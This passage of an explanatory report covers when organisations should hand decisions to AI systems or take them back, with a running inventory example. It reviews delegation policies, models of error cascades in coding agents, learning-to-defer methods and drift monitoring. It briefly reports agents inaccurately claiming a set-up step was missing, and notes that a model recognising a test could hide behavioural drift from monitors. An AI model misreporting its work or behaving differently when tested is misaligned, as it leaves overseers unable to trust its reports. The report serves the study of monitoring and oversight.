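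The choice of α depends partly on what the organisation believes about its environment, which it can't observe directly. Suppose the distributor's environment is either normal or disrupted, and last week the firm put the chance of disruption at 10%. Disruptions start in 5% of normal weeks and end in 20% of disrupted ones. Before seeing anything new, the firm should therefore put this week's chance at 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%. The AI then reads the week's orders and supplier notices and puts 70% on disruption. Bayes' rule combines the two:

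(0.7 × 0.125) / (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875) = 25%

Dixon uses this belief to calculate a measure of danger called Belief-at-Risk, H(1 + D)C, where H is the belief's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, D is how far the belief has just moved, and C is the expected loss. If disruption counts as a loss of 1 and normal conditions as 0, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 0.05 when the estimated probability of disruption is steady at 10% to 0.22 in the week of the alarm. A penalty of α times this number pushes the policy to give the AI less authority. The policy also takes into account the expected return, ordinary risk, the distance from the reference, the cost of intervening and later decisions. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

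Because Belief-at-Risk multiplies by uncertainty, it falls when the organisation becomes sure that things are bad. At a steady 99% chance of disruption, it is only 0.08, lower than at 25%. The other terms would then have to restrain the AI. Dixon notes that other risk measures could replace this one, which seems advisable for an organisation worried about shocks.

Dixon compared the POMDP with five simpler policies in a simulated investment market. Static delegation keeps the AI's weight fixed. A confidence threshold relies on the AI's stated confidence, while reliability-only delegation relies on its track record. Bayesian shrinkage pulls the decision towards the reference, and the "SR 11-7 style" policy is modelled on US bank regulators' guidance on model risk. All six used the same information and beliefs. Dixon ran 100 simulations for each level of AI quality and scored every policy on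 the same "governance utility", which rewards useful AI advice and penalises risky delegation.

| AI quality | Best policy | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage (−0.0016) | POMDP (−0.0022) |
| Fragile | POMDP (0.0482) | SR 11-7 style (0.0389) |
| Improving | POMDP (0.0557) | SR 11-7 style (0.0077) |
| High | POMDP (0.0472) | SR 11-7 style (−0.0042) |

Shrinkage performs best when the AI is always poor, though only by a tiny margin. In that case, an organisation gains nothing from an elaborate method for repeatedly reconsidering whether to trust the AI.

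The POMDP was built to maximise governance utility, so its wins on that measure are less impressive than they look. On the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment return relative to risk, its average rank was 3.00 out of six, level with the confidence threshold and only slightly ahead of shrinkage at 3.25. This is fairly weak evidence that an ordinary firm would notice the POMDP's advantage.

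A separate set of 500 simulations per scenario compared the policy with following the AI without restraint. When the AI was excellent, unrestrained use produced average growth of 8.9% a year, against 6.1% under the policy and 4.7% for the reference alone. When the AI was fragile and failed, unrestrained use lost 2.5% a year, while the policy gained 5.6%. The policy works like insurance, giving up some growth when the AI is excellent to avoid losses when it fails. If those were the only two possibilities, the policy would produce higher average growth than unrestrained use as long as the chance of a fragile AI was above about one in four.

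Blending requires a decision that can be averaged and a reference that still works, and a changed environment may remove either. A firm can order 90 seals instead of 80 or 120, but it can't sensibly average "reorder from the usual supplier" with "ration the last 20". The flood also makes the EOQ formula fail as badly as the AI, so moving authority from one to the other would achieve little.

### Incidents that lead to more incidents

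Dixon's hidden states describe the environment, but an AI agent can also cause its own run of errors. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then misdiagnose the next problem because the edit produced misleading output. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) build a model of delegation around such runs in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* They count state incidents, in which the AI holds or passes on a false picture of the project, and action incidents, in which it attempts something that it can't or mustn't do. In one logged session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. Later it reported that a set-up step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step.

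They model the timing of incidents as a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate now = base rate + the fading effects of past incidents

Suppose the base rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises the rate by 0.3, an increase that halves every hour. Just after an isolated incident the rate is 0.4, and an hour later it is 0.25. An incident can raise the rate of its own type or of the other type.

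Yan and colleagues first tested whether incident history helps predict incidents in two datasets of real agent logs. The first, AgentLogs, records coding agents at work on GitHub. They fitted their models on part of the data and tested them on 78 further sessions containing 52 incidents. Adding incident history improved the prediction of when incidents would happen by 10.0 nats, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. (With each nat gained, the observed record is about 2.7 times as likely under the model.) On the second, ODCV-Bench, which covers agents working under competing goals and constraints, the gain was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.0.

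So recent errors carry some information about the next one. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already tried out model specifications before the larger test and their incident labels are provisional. It is also unclear, more basically, whether errors cluster because one causes the next or because some sessions are harder than others. Either explanation would justify closer human attention after an error, but only the causal one implies that catching an error early prevents later ones, which the rest of their model depends on.

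In that model, a project is always in one of two modes. In the human-directed mode, a person chooses what to do, with AI help, and how much effort to spend checking the AI's work. In the autonomous mode, the AI acts with only a small automatic safeguard. The controller also sets the rate of switching between modes. A higher rate shortens the expected wait for a switch, but the exact moment stays random, so Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need a separate emergency override. The objective is the project's progress and final quality, minus the costs of operating, checking, switching and unpredictable results.

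Choosing checking and switching together matters because each affects the value of the other. A person who has taken over can check heavily until the effects of a cluster of errors fade, then check less and hand the work back. Yan and colleagues trained a policy to do this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. The policy saw 40 running counts of past incidents that faded at different speeds. These are its average scores in simulation, where higher is better:

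| Policy | Starting with the AI | Starting with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, with incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without fading counts | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person throughout | – | −96.0 |

The policy with incident history did better than both fixed arrangements. Without the fading counts, the same learning method did worse than leaving a person in charge throughout. Two other learning methods that Yan and colleagues tried still did poorly with the counts, so the benefit depends on the learning method as well as on the information the policy is given.

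The share of time people were in control depended heavily on the assumptions. For projects that started with the AI, it was 0.9% when incidents had half their normal tendency to cause others, 46.4% at the normal level, and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 75% to 125% of its baseline cut human control from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher switching fee made the policy stay longer in whichever mode it started in. The gap between the distributor's two thresholds has the same effect, although this policy had no thresholds programmed into it.

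Yan and colleagues assume that the controller sees every relevant incident at once, that the AI itself doesn't change, and that checking makes errors less likely to lead to more errors. They also let the effect of past incidents fade, so autonomy becomes attractive again after a quiet period. This fading suits a coding agent that is temporarily confused better than a supplier that has moved overseas. After a lasting change, a quiet period under human supervision might only reflect careful checking.

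### Deferring case by case

A single error rate can hide where the errors are. Suppose 40 of the AI's 150 weekly mistakes after the shock are on the 800 standard orders and 110 are on the 200 orders for building contractors. On standard orders, the AI still errs only 5% of the time and costs $11 a decision. If buyers still err 8% of the time on contractors' orders, returning only those orders to the buyers brings the weekly cost to $13,200, compared with $31,000 if the AI handled every order and $22,000 if the buyers did.

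This works only if someone can tell the two kinds of order apart before deciding who handles them. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who hand over whole categories of cases because they can't see the differences within a category. It shows that the AI that performs best alone may not be the best one to delegate to. For instance, if travellers never use a booking agent for business trips, its designer should make it better at personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business ones. By the same logic, once the distributor has taken back contractors' orders, it should judge and retrain the AI on standard orders only.

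Learning to defer trains a system to choose, for each case, whether it or a person should decide. The standard version has a classifier h, which predicts an answer, and a rejector r, which equals 1 if the case goes to a human expert and 0 if it doesn't. Training aims to minimise the average number of mistakes by whoever decides:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y)]

In this formula, x is the case, y is the right answer and m is the expert's answer. Each 1(…) equals one for a mistake and zero for a correct answer. The best rule is to defer to the expert when the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer. If the expert has an 80% chance of being right and the most likely answer has a 60% chance, the expert should decide.

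The loss leaves out the cost of the expert's time. In the reordering example, a buyer costs $5 more than the AI and an error costs $200, so a buyer should handle an order only if doing so lowers the chance of error by more than 2.5 percentage points. A system also can't easily learn from a count of mistakes, because small adjustments to a model usually leave the count unchanged. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute. A common one treats "defer" as an extra answer and rewards the system for choosing it on training cases that the expert got right.

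Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop the standard method's assumption that the expert's reliability never changes. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their rejector accounts for time and, in one version, for whether the expert was right on recently deferred cases. The same adjustment would matter to the distributor. If tired buyers err 12% of the time late on Friday, the AI's break-even error rate rises from 10.5% to 14.5%.

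Mou and colleagues tested this version on picture labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. It raised the joint accuracy of system and expert from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to confirm. They also found gains on chest X-rays and hate speech with simulated experts, but exaggerated the radiologists' drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

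Most of the gain in the picture test came from learning the expert's usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced that gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it added only 0.58 points in the case Mou and colleagues highlight. The test is therefore better evidence about predictable tiredness than about unexpected drops in accuracy. Mou and colleagues also assume that the task stays fixed, meaning that the same picture always has the same chance of each label. They note that a system that rarely defers to the expert can't detect when the expert recovers, which is the distributor's shadow-run problem with the roles reversed.

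In forecasting, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change as well. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either makes its own forecast or pays a fee for an outside expert's. Each option is scored by its squared error plus any fee. The model includes hidden regimes, such as ordinary demand and a demand surge, and tracks how the experts' forecasts move together within each regime. Consulting one expert can therefore improve the system's estimates about experts it didn't consult. If two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one removes 64% of the uncertainty (variance) about the other.

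On three real datasets, the method had a lower average cost than eight other methods that also learned only from the options they chose. Its advantage over the best of them ranged from about 1% to 9.6%. On one dataset, it consulted an expert less often as the fee rose, from every time when advice was free to 60.6% of the time at a fee of 0.8 and never at a fee of 6.4. The experts in these tests were simple statistical models, so the results don't show that the method could predict how people behave.

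Montreuil and colleagues learn the regimes from an archive and then freeze the model's structure. The system can keep updating its estimate of which regime it is in, but it can't add new regimes. Their guarantees also hold only if the candidate models are already accurate. The method should therefore cope best with changes that resemble something in the archive.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns without an archive. The available experts and their reliability change over time, and the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right. Regret is the gap between the system's total loss and that of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, total regret grows no faster than the number of decisions to the power 2/3, so the bound on average regret halves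 each time the number of decisions grows eightfold.

The system sometimes chooses at random so that it can learn about options it would otherwise ignore. Under the schedule in the main theorem, it does this for half of the earliest decisions, falling to 10% by the thousandth. The distributor would have about 150 random choices in its first 1,000 orders, and each mistake could cost up to $200. Firms might tolerate this when showing adverts, but few would accept it for purchasing.

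Dang and colleagues assume a fixed rule linking each input to the probability of each right answer. Their hardest test on real data used a stream of 100,000 news articles on four topics and three artificial experts whose specialities shifted over time while the meaning of the topics stayed the same. Their benchmark is also undemanding if conditions change a lot, because the best fixed strategy over a whole year could be poor both before and after a shock. None of the three extensions addresses goal drift, since each takes the standard for a right answer as given.

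### When delegation changes the problems

All these comparisons assume that a person and an AI would face the same decisions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) also relax this assumption. They judge a delegate by how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and which options and problems it can access (its reach).

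Herrmann and colleagues illustrate reach with Alice and Bob, who have identical beliefs and goals and must decide whether to open boxes with uncertain payoffs. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. Each box is equally likely to come up. Each person's score is their losses, including missed gains, minus their gains, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. Although Bob is no wiser than Alice, she should delegate to him because he faces better problems, even if he charges a modest fee, which is a mild form of misalignment.

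Better information alone may not be enough to justify delegating. In another example, Bob gets a useful clue about what a box contains, but his payoff differs from Alice's by an amount she can't predict. His choices earn her about 1.92 on average over the twelve equally likely cases, while always opening the box would earn her 2.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that delegating every possible decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment and very high trust in its beliefs. Delegating particular kinds of decision requires much less, because the person only has to expect a better result on the problems likely to arise. This supports choosing what to delegate by type of decision. The proofs assume that the person and the agent are ideally rational, which neither people nor current AI systems are, and the box examples use invented payoffs.

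Giving an agent more reach can also make things worse. Suppose the distributor lets its ordering agent negotiate with new suppliers. The agent might find cheaper seals, but it might also sign an exclusive contract, which no reordering clerk ever had to consider. The firm couldn't use the agent's error rate on ordinary orders to predict how well it would handle contracts. If the firm later takes the decision back, the buyers inherit the contract too. Adding a tool to an agent therefore changes the mix of decisions much as a shift in the market would, except that the firm causes the change and can anticipate it.

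Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn by trial and error whether to delegate, and in their preliminary simulations this process settled on the better choice. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. For example, a firm can absorb the losses from a hundred bad orders for pump seals while it learns, but perhaps not the losses from one bad exclusive contract.

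### What simulations cannot show

A simulation can show that a rule follows from its assumptions, and sometimes that a plausible rule fails. For example, Dixon's result for persistently poor AI refutes the idea that the most adaptive policy always does best. But a simulation can't show that its assumptions are true. In Yan and colleagues' simulator, checking weakens the chain of errors by design, so their results can't show that it does so in a real software team, however many simulations they run.

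Dixon also ran the policy on historical market data with stored AI outputs, but created the unreliable AI by altering those outputs. The test therefore shows only how the policy responds to designed failures. Real failures may look different, and may affect the reference at the same time.

The sensitivity results are probably the most useful findings here for a firm, and they are discouraging. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, raising the fixed cost of human operation from 25% below its baseline to 25% above shifted control from mostly human to mostly AI. Few firms are likely to know their supervision costs, or how often their staff would err after a shock, much more accurately than to within 25%. A firm could apply the formulas correctly and still choose the wrong arrangement because its inputs were slightly off.

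The models also assume that when the policy returns a decision to a person, that person is available and able to do the work, and that everyone follows the rule. A simulation can't test whether managers would really withdraw a system at 12%, or whether a buyer who hasn't placed an order for two years would still err only 8% of the time, because its designer must assume the answers.

Finally, a simulation can only include shocks that somebody thought of. Dixon's policy chooses among a fixed list of hidden states, and Montreuil and colleagues' system chooses among regimes learned from its archive. Either would have to match a new event to the closest state or regime it already has, much as the distributor's reordering program treats the flood as an ordinary shortage.

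## Detecting that a delegated task has changed

A distributor that plans to take ordering back from its AI when the error rate reaches 12% needs to know when that happens. It has to infer this from the system's inputs and outputs and, after a while, from how the orders turned out, because nobody can observe an error rate directly.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Inputs are the facts the system receives, such as who is ordering and how much. Monitoring them takes little effort and reveals covariate shift as soon as contractors' share of orders starts to grow. It doesn't show whether the growth does any harm, and it misses concept drift that leaves the mix of inputs unchanged.

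A system's outputs are its decisions and its stated confidence in them. Like inputs, they can reveal covariate shift. They can also reveal that a vendor has replaced the model, because the same inputs then produce different orders. But an unchanged model treats familiar inputs as it always did, so concept drift that doesn't show up in the inputs won't show up in the outputs either.

Outcomes, such as stockouts and surplus stock, reveal any drift that raises the firm's current measure of error. They are the last of the three signals to arrive and often cost money to collect. None of the three reveals goal drift, because the firm still scores outcomes by its old standard.

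Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, showed that input monitoring can fail completely. They built a synthetic copy of a survey on mental health among technology workers, with a model that predicted who had sought treatment. They then gradually weakened the link between treatment and how far a person's condition interfered with work, without changing the inputs. The model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. One standard input monitor never raised an alarm. Another raised one at 14 of the 21 steps, including early ones where the model was still working well, so its alarms did not indicate whether the model was failing.

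The simulation held the inputs fixed, so it can't show how often real drift leaves them unchanged. It does suggest that stress tests before deployment could show a firm which relationships to watch. Lafrance and colleagues weakened five relationships by up to half, and only one of these changes pushed precision below their limit.

### A cumulative-sum chart

If outcomes are available, a cumulative-sum chart is a simple way to use them. Suppose an auditor picks 100 of the AI's orders at random each week and checks them. Normally 4 are wrong, and after a shock 15 are. The auditor keeps a running sum:

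new sum = max(0, old sum + this week's errors − 8.3)

The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes 10. The figure of 8.3 is (15 − 4) / ln(15 / 4), the weekly error count that would fit the normal rate of 4 and the shocked rate of 15 about equally well, so a higher count is evidence of a shock. In a normal week, the auditor adds 4 and subtracts 8.3, which keeps the sum at or near zero. If the count jumps to 15, the sum reaches 6.7 in the first week and 13.4 in the second, which triggers the alarm.

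That assumes the auditor can tell within the week whether an order was wrong. If outcomes take four weeks to arrive, results from the first bad week come in during week five and results from the second during week six, when the alarm sounds. At $9,000 a week, the delay raises the total loss from $18,000 to $54,000.

Lowering the threshold makes the alarm sound sooner but also causes more false alarms. This table gives the average time between false alarms if the normal error rate is exactly 4% and mistakes are independent. The last two columns show when the alarm would sound if each week's errors matched the expected number and outcomes were immediate.

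| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Errors rise to 15% | Errors rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 year | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| 2 | About 8 years | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| 5 | About 300 years | Week 1 | Week 2 |
| 10 | Over 10,000 years | Week 2 | Week 3 |

A threshold of 10 looks far too cautious on these figures, but some margin is sensible because false alarms are more common than the table suggests. Mistakes often come in batches, for instance when one contractor's odd order leads the AI to make several errors, and the normal error rate is itself an estimate.

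The number of audits matters at least as much as the threshold. With 20 audits a week instead of 100, the auditor would expect 3 errors a week after the shock and subtract 1.66 from each week's count. The sum would grow by only 1.34 a week and pass 10 in week eight.

The chart is also tuned to detect a particular size of change. If errors doubled from 4% to 8%, the expected count would still be below 8.3, and the chart might not signal for months. The distributor can accept that delay because the AI is still cheaper than the buyers at 8%, but a hospital probably couldn't.

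### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A more familiar approach is to run an ordinary significance test every week. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test and independent samples, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports that several widely used drift detectors also have no guaranteed limit on false alarms under continuous monitoring. A cumulative-sum chart limits the average rate of false alarms, but it will eventually give one if it runs long enough.

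Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test with a stricter guarantee. It also ignores shifts that do little damage. The test raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

U is a cautious upper estimate of the model's normal error rate, L is a cautious lower estimate of its error rate in use, and ε is the increase the user will tolerate. Suppose the distributor is confident that the normal rate is no higher than 6.5% and will tolerate an increase of 4 percentage points. The alarm then sounds only once the firm is confident that the rate is above 10.5%, which is the AI's break-even point with the buyers. L stays valid however often someone checks it. If the increase never exceeds ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses.

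The guarantee holds for any form of drift, but it requires true outcomes for at least some cases, independent observations, and a loss with an upper limit. A firm worried about rare, enormous losses would have to cap them in the calculation. The audited cases must also be representative, or the test will track the error rate only on those cases.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them, or shifted and distorted them. Only the last change consistently set off the alarm, although it would arguably bother a person least. So a firm shouldn't rely on its staff's sense of which changes will affect a model.

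When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it can be very slow to detect a change. If the distributor's AI errs 4% of the time for a year and then 15%, the average takes another 76 weeks to pass 10.5%, even without allowing for sampling noise. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a limit on their average frequency, much like that of the cumulative-sum chart. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related scheme and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more. The most damaging shifts are therefore the quickest to detect, at least when outcomes are known promptly.

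Conformal test martingales rank each new error against errors from a period when the system worked well, and bet on where it will rank. If nothing has changed, a new error is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so no betting strategy makes money on average. For example, one bet on large errors multiplies the stake by 1.45 when a forecast error is larger than 95% of the earlier ones, and by 0.55 when it is smaller than 95% of them. Thirteen of these large errors in a row would turn $1 into more than $100. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100.

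This test detects any change, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds weights that correct for a changed mix of cases. If contractors go from a tenth of orders to half, each earlier contractor order gets a weight of 5 (0.5 / 0.1) and each other earlier order gets about 0.56 (0.5 / 0.9). The test then compares new errors with those the firm should expect from the new mix. In one experiment with medical spending data, the unweighted test raised an alarm over a shift that had made the model's prediction ranges more reliable, while the weighted test adapted to the shift and did not raise one.

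Prinster and colleagues run a second test on the inputs alone to help diagnose the cause of an alarm. If only the main test raises an alarm, they conclude that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both tests do, they diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. But mixed drift would also set off both tests, so a firm that accepted the second diagnosis might collect more data about contractors when it needed to retrain.

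On three datasets with harmful concept drift, the weighted test raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 537, 603 and 803 with the same limit on false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to their method because it has to show that average loss has risen, which is harder than showing that errors look different, as the weighted test does.

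The weighted test's guarantee also assumes that the weights are right and that outcomes arrive one by one. Prinster and colleagues later found that their original theorem was false without the added condition that any dependence on past cases must be on their values and not their order. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments, but a firm relying on such a guarantee should still check that it is using the current version.

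### When outcomes arrive late or never

A card company may wait weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". In Lafrance and colleagues' simulation, a monitor that received outcomes immediately first raised an alarm about ten days into the drift, and one that received them a week late took about a week longer. Monitors that received outcomes a month or a year late raised no alarm, partly because the simulation ended after 33 days.

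During the blind period, firms often monitor proxies such as the distribution of the model's scores. Solozobov tested three kinds of proxy on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift added. Combined, they detected covariate shift and mixed drift every time but never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Solozobov also proposes four kinds that were not tested, including signals from the operational process and disagreement between models, which might detect more.

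Another common proxy is the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model's predictions at 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time, so its average confidence estimates its accuracy. But concept drift also breaks the calibration, and Solozobov notes that the estimate then tends to be too high when the firm most needs it to be accurate.

More elaborate methods have a similar weakness. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and raise an alarm when such cases become more common. The second model can be quite poor at predicting errors. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually at least three-quarters of the cases it flagged were high-error ones. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if wrongly flagged cases don't become more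 common once the first model is in use. If the inputs don't change, the second model's predictions won't change either, even if the outcomes do.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, detect failures by measuring disagreement between versions of a model. Their method samples many alternative versions that also fit the training data, then finds the one that disagrees with the original on the largest share of new cases. The versions mostly agree on familiar cases and diverge on unfamiliar ones. They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later years, its performance barely dropped and the monitor raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients to the cases it ran on, its performance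 fell and the monitor detected the drop.

The method was less dependable with small samples. Given 50 cases from a new hospital, it detected failures 99% of the time on tissue slides but 69% of the time on heart-disease records, and the second figure varied widely between runs. The proof behind the method assumes that the right answer for any given case stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept drift, where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that a change in this relation alone doesn't affect the model's behaviour, so only new outcomes can reveal it.

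A small number of true outcomes helps a lot. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a larger number of judgments by another AI. Suppose an AI judge reviews 1,000 orders and marks 9% as wrong. People check another 100 and find 14% wrong, but the judge marked only 8% of those same orders as wrong. The judge seems to underestimate the error rate by about six percentage points, so the estimated rate is 9 + (14 − 8) = 15%. Because of this correction, the limit on false alarms holds even if the judge is inaccurate, and a more accurate judge only makes the alarm faster.

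In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 AI labels per step to monitor a language model that answered exam-style questions. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Combining the true and AI labels raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With the strongest AI judge and an improved way of weighting its labels, the alarm came at about step 450, still about 170 steps late even though the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

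The AI labels therefore save some time but don't replace outcomes that arrive promptly. If outcomes take four weeks, the distributor would probably do better to pay an experienced buyer to judge a random sample of orders within days, and later check those judgments against what happened.

### Monitoring language-model agents

The model behind an AI agent can also change without notice, and so can a language model that the firm uses as the judge. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, therefore records which judge produced each score and compares every run with two earlier periods. If all the scores move at once, an engineer can suspect the judge before blaming the system under test.

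*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for changes in a model's behaviour. When the test finds no drift, it reports how large a drift it could have missed, which most monitoring leaves out. In one experiment, harmful training changed only some dimensions of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed the change. Letting the model reason for a few hundred tokens before answering hid most of the drift. A firm should therefore test an agent in the same configuration it works in, though this could still miss drift in a model that recognises the test.

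Other monitors look for an agent that strays from its task. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) checks whether an agent's actions still fit its role, its goal and the evidence it has gathered. The two larger models tested as monitors scored above 93% on F1 (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) and flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs. These are good results, but if the distributor's agent made 1,000 harmless runs a week, someone could still have up to 42 false alarms to review.

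It is also unclear how well such results carry over to ordinary use. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), another drift detector, ranked a bad prompt above a good one 92% of the time, but the test used 100 prompts that its developers wrote by hand. When they showed the detector's alerts to six commercial models, the models became less likely to make things up, but on average no better at verifying their work, avoiding destructive actions or protecting secrets.

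These evaluations mostly test whether the agent has changed, but the distributor also needs to know whether its problem has changed. An agent that keeps to its role, pursues its assigned goal and cites accurate stock records can still keep ordering seals from a factory that has flooded.

### What a good record can hide

Even outcomes that arrive quickly can mislead if they cover only some cases. A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so its record may improve when its model starts to reject good ones. Waiting longer doesn't help, because these outcomes never arrive; *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) assigns them an infinite arrival time. To learn whether rejected applicants would repay, the lender could approve a small random share of them, at the cost of some bad loans. That seems reasonable for small loans, but randomly releasing prisoners judged dangerous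 seems unacceptable.

A system can also change the behaviour it predicts. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, give predictive policing as an example of a dangerous feedback loop. Police send officers to a district where a model predicts crime, the officers record more crime there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that deciding what to monitor then becomes a causal question. The firm has to work out what would have happened without the system, which ordinary records may not show.

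Interventions can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose a hospital model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication. Doctors treat them all, and the treatment prevents half of the complications, so 20 patients fall ill instead of 40. The model now appears to overestimate the risk. If the risk without treatment later rose to 80% and the model still predicted 40%, 40 treated patients would fall ill and the model would appear accurate.

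Feng, Gossmann and colleagues studied this problem in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022). Monitoring only untreated patients doesn't easily solve it, because they are mostly patients the model rates as low-risk. The paper develops a cumulative-sum chart that adjusts its alarm threshold to account for treatment. Its simulations also suggest that a decline in the model's performance may take longer to detect when doctors trust the model too much. The distributor has a similar problem if a warehouse clerk quietly corrects bad orders before they cause harm.

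Goals can change while accuracy stays high. If the distributor's owners raise their target for stock, a system that keeps meeting the old target will have a perfect record but be doing the wrong task. The definition of an outcome can also change. In their supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults, from around the time doctors switched to a new set of diagnosis codes. In one in six diagnostic categories, the recorded frequency abruptly rose or fell by more than 20%, which is faster than patients' health could have changed. A statistical monitor might detect the change, but someone would have to know about the new codes to interpret it.

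The only reliable defence against goal drift is probably to ask the owners regularly what they now want. An organisation can schedule this, and should also ask after events such as losing a major customer.

### Signs that a decision is losing its structure

All of these tests measure whether a system has got worse at an already defined task. An organisation also needs to know whether the definition still fits the task. Three signs seem worth watching, and each corresponds to a requirement in Simon's account of well structured problems.

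| Sign | What may be missing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More cases fall outside known categories | A way to represent the situation | Tested as a sign of lower accuracy, but not of lost structure |
| Experts disagree on the right answer | A definite test of a solution | Plausible, untested |
| People override for reasons the system has no field for | A way to represent new information | Plausible, untested |

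**Unfamiliar cases.** Saria and Subbaswamy describe two checks for an individual case: whether it resembles the training data, and whether the model did well on similar cases. Nguyen and colleagues' hospital results suggest that a rise in unfamiliar cases can be a warning sign of falling accuracy. But an unfamiliar case, such as an order for a new size of seal, can still have an obvious answer. A case can also look familiar without having an obvious answer, as in the first days of the flood, when every order looks normal.

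**Disagreement between experts.** Suppose two buyers separately judge the same 50 orders each month and usually agree on 46. If the AI makes many more mistakes after a price change but the buyers still agree on what it should have done, that suggests the AI needs repair. After the flood, one buyer might want to ration seals while the other would pay double elsewhere, and the firm may have no rule for deciding who is right. If agreement fell to 30 orders, managers should suspect that the problem itself had changed. Disagreement between models, which Nguyen and colleagues did test, is a poor substitute because the models can all reflect the same outdated picture of the problem.

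When buyers reject the AI's order, the software might ask them to choose between "wrong quantity", "wrong date" and "other". A growing share of "other", with notes about the flood, would suggest that the buyers are using information the system has no field for. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar process for hospitals, in which frontline staff would flag possible changes for a committee to review, but they don't test it. People also override systems out of habit or dislike, so someone has to read the notes as well as count them.

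The firm could track all three counts on cumulative-sum charts, but it would have to guess the thresholds, because nobody knows how large a rise normally precedes trouble. Until someone tests these signs, it is better to use them to start an investigation than to take the decision back from the AI automatically.

The second and third signs also depend on people still looking at cases, because a system that acts alone produces no overrides and buyers can't disagree about orders they never see. The distributor could keep sending a small random share of orders to its buyers, who would decide before seeing the AI's proposal. This would preserve both signs and keep the firm's estimate of the buyers' own error rate up to date.

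## Laboratory experiments on decision aids in predictable and changing conditions

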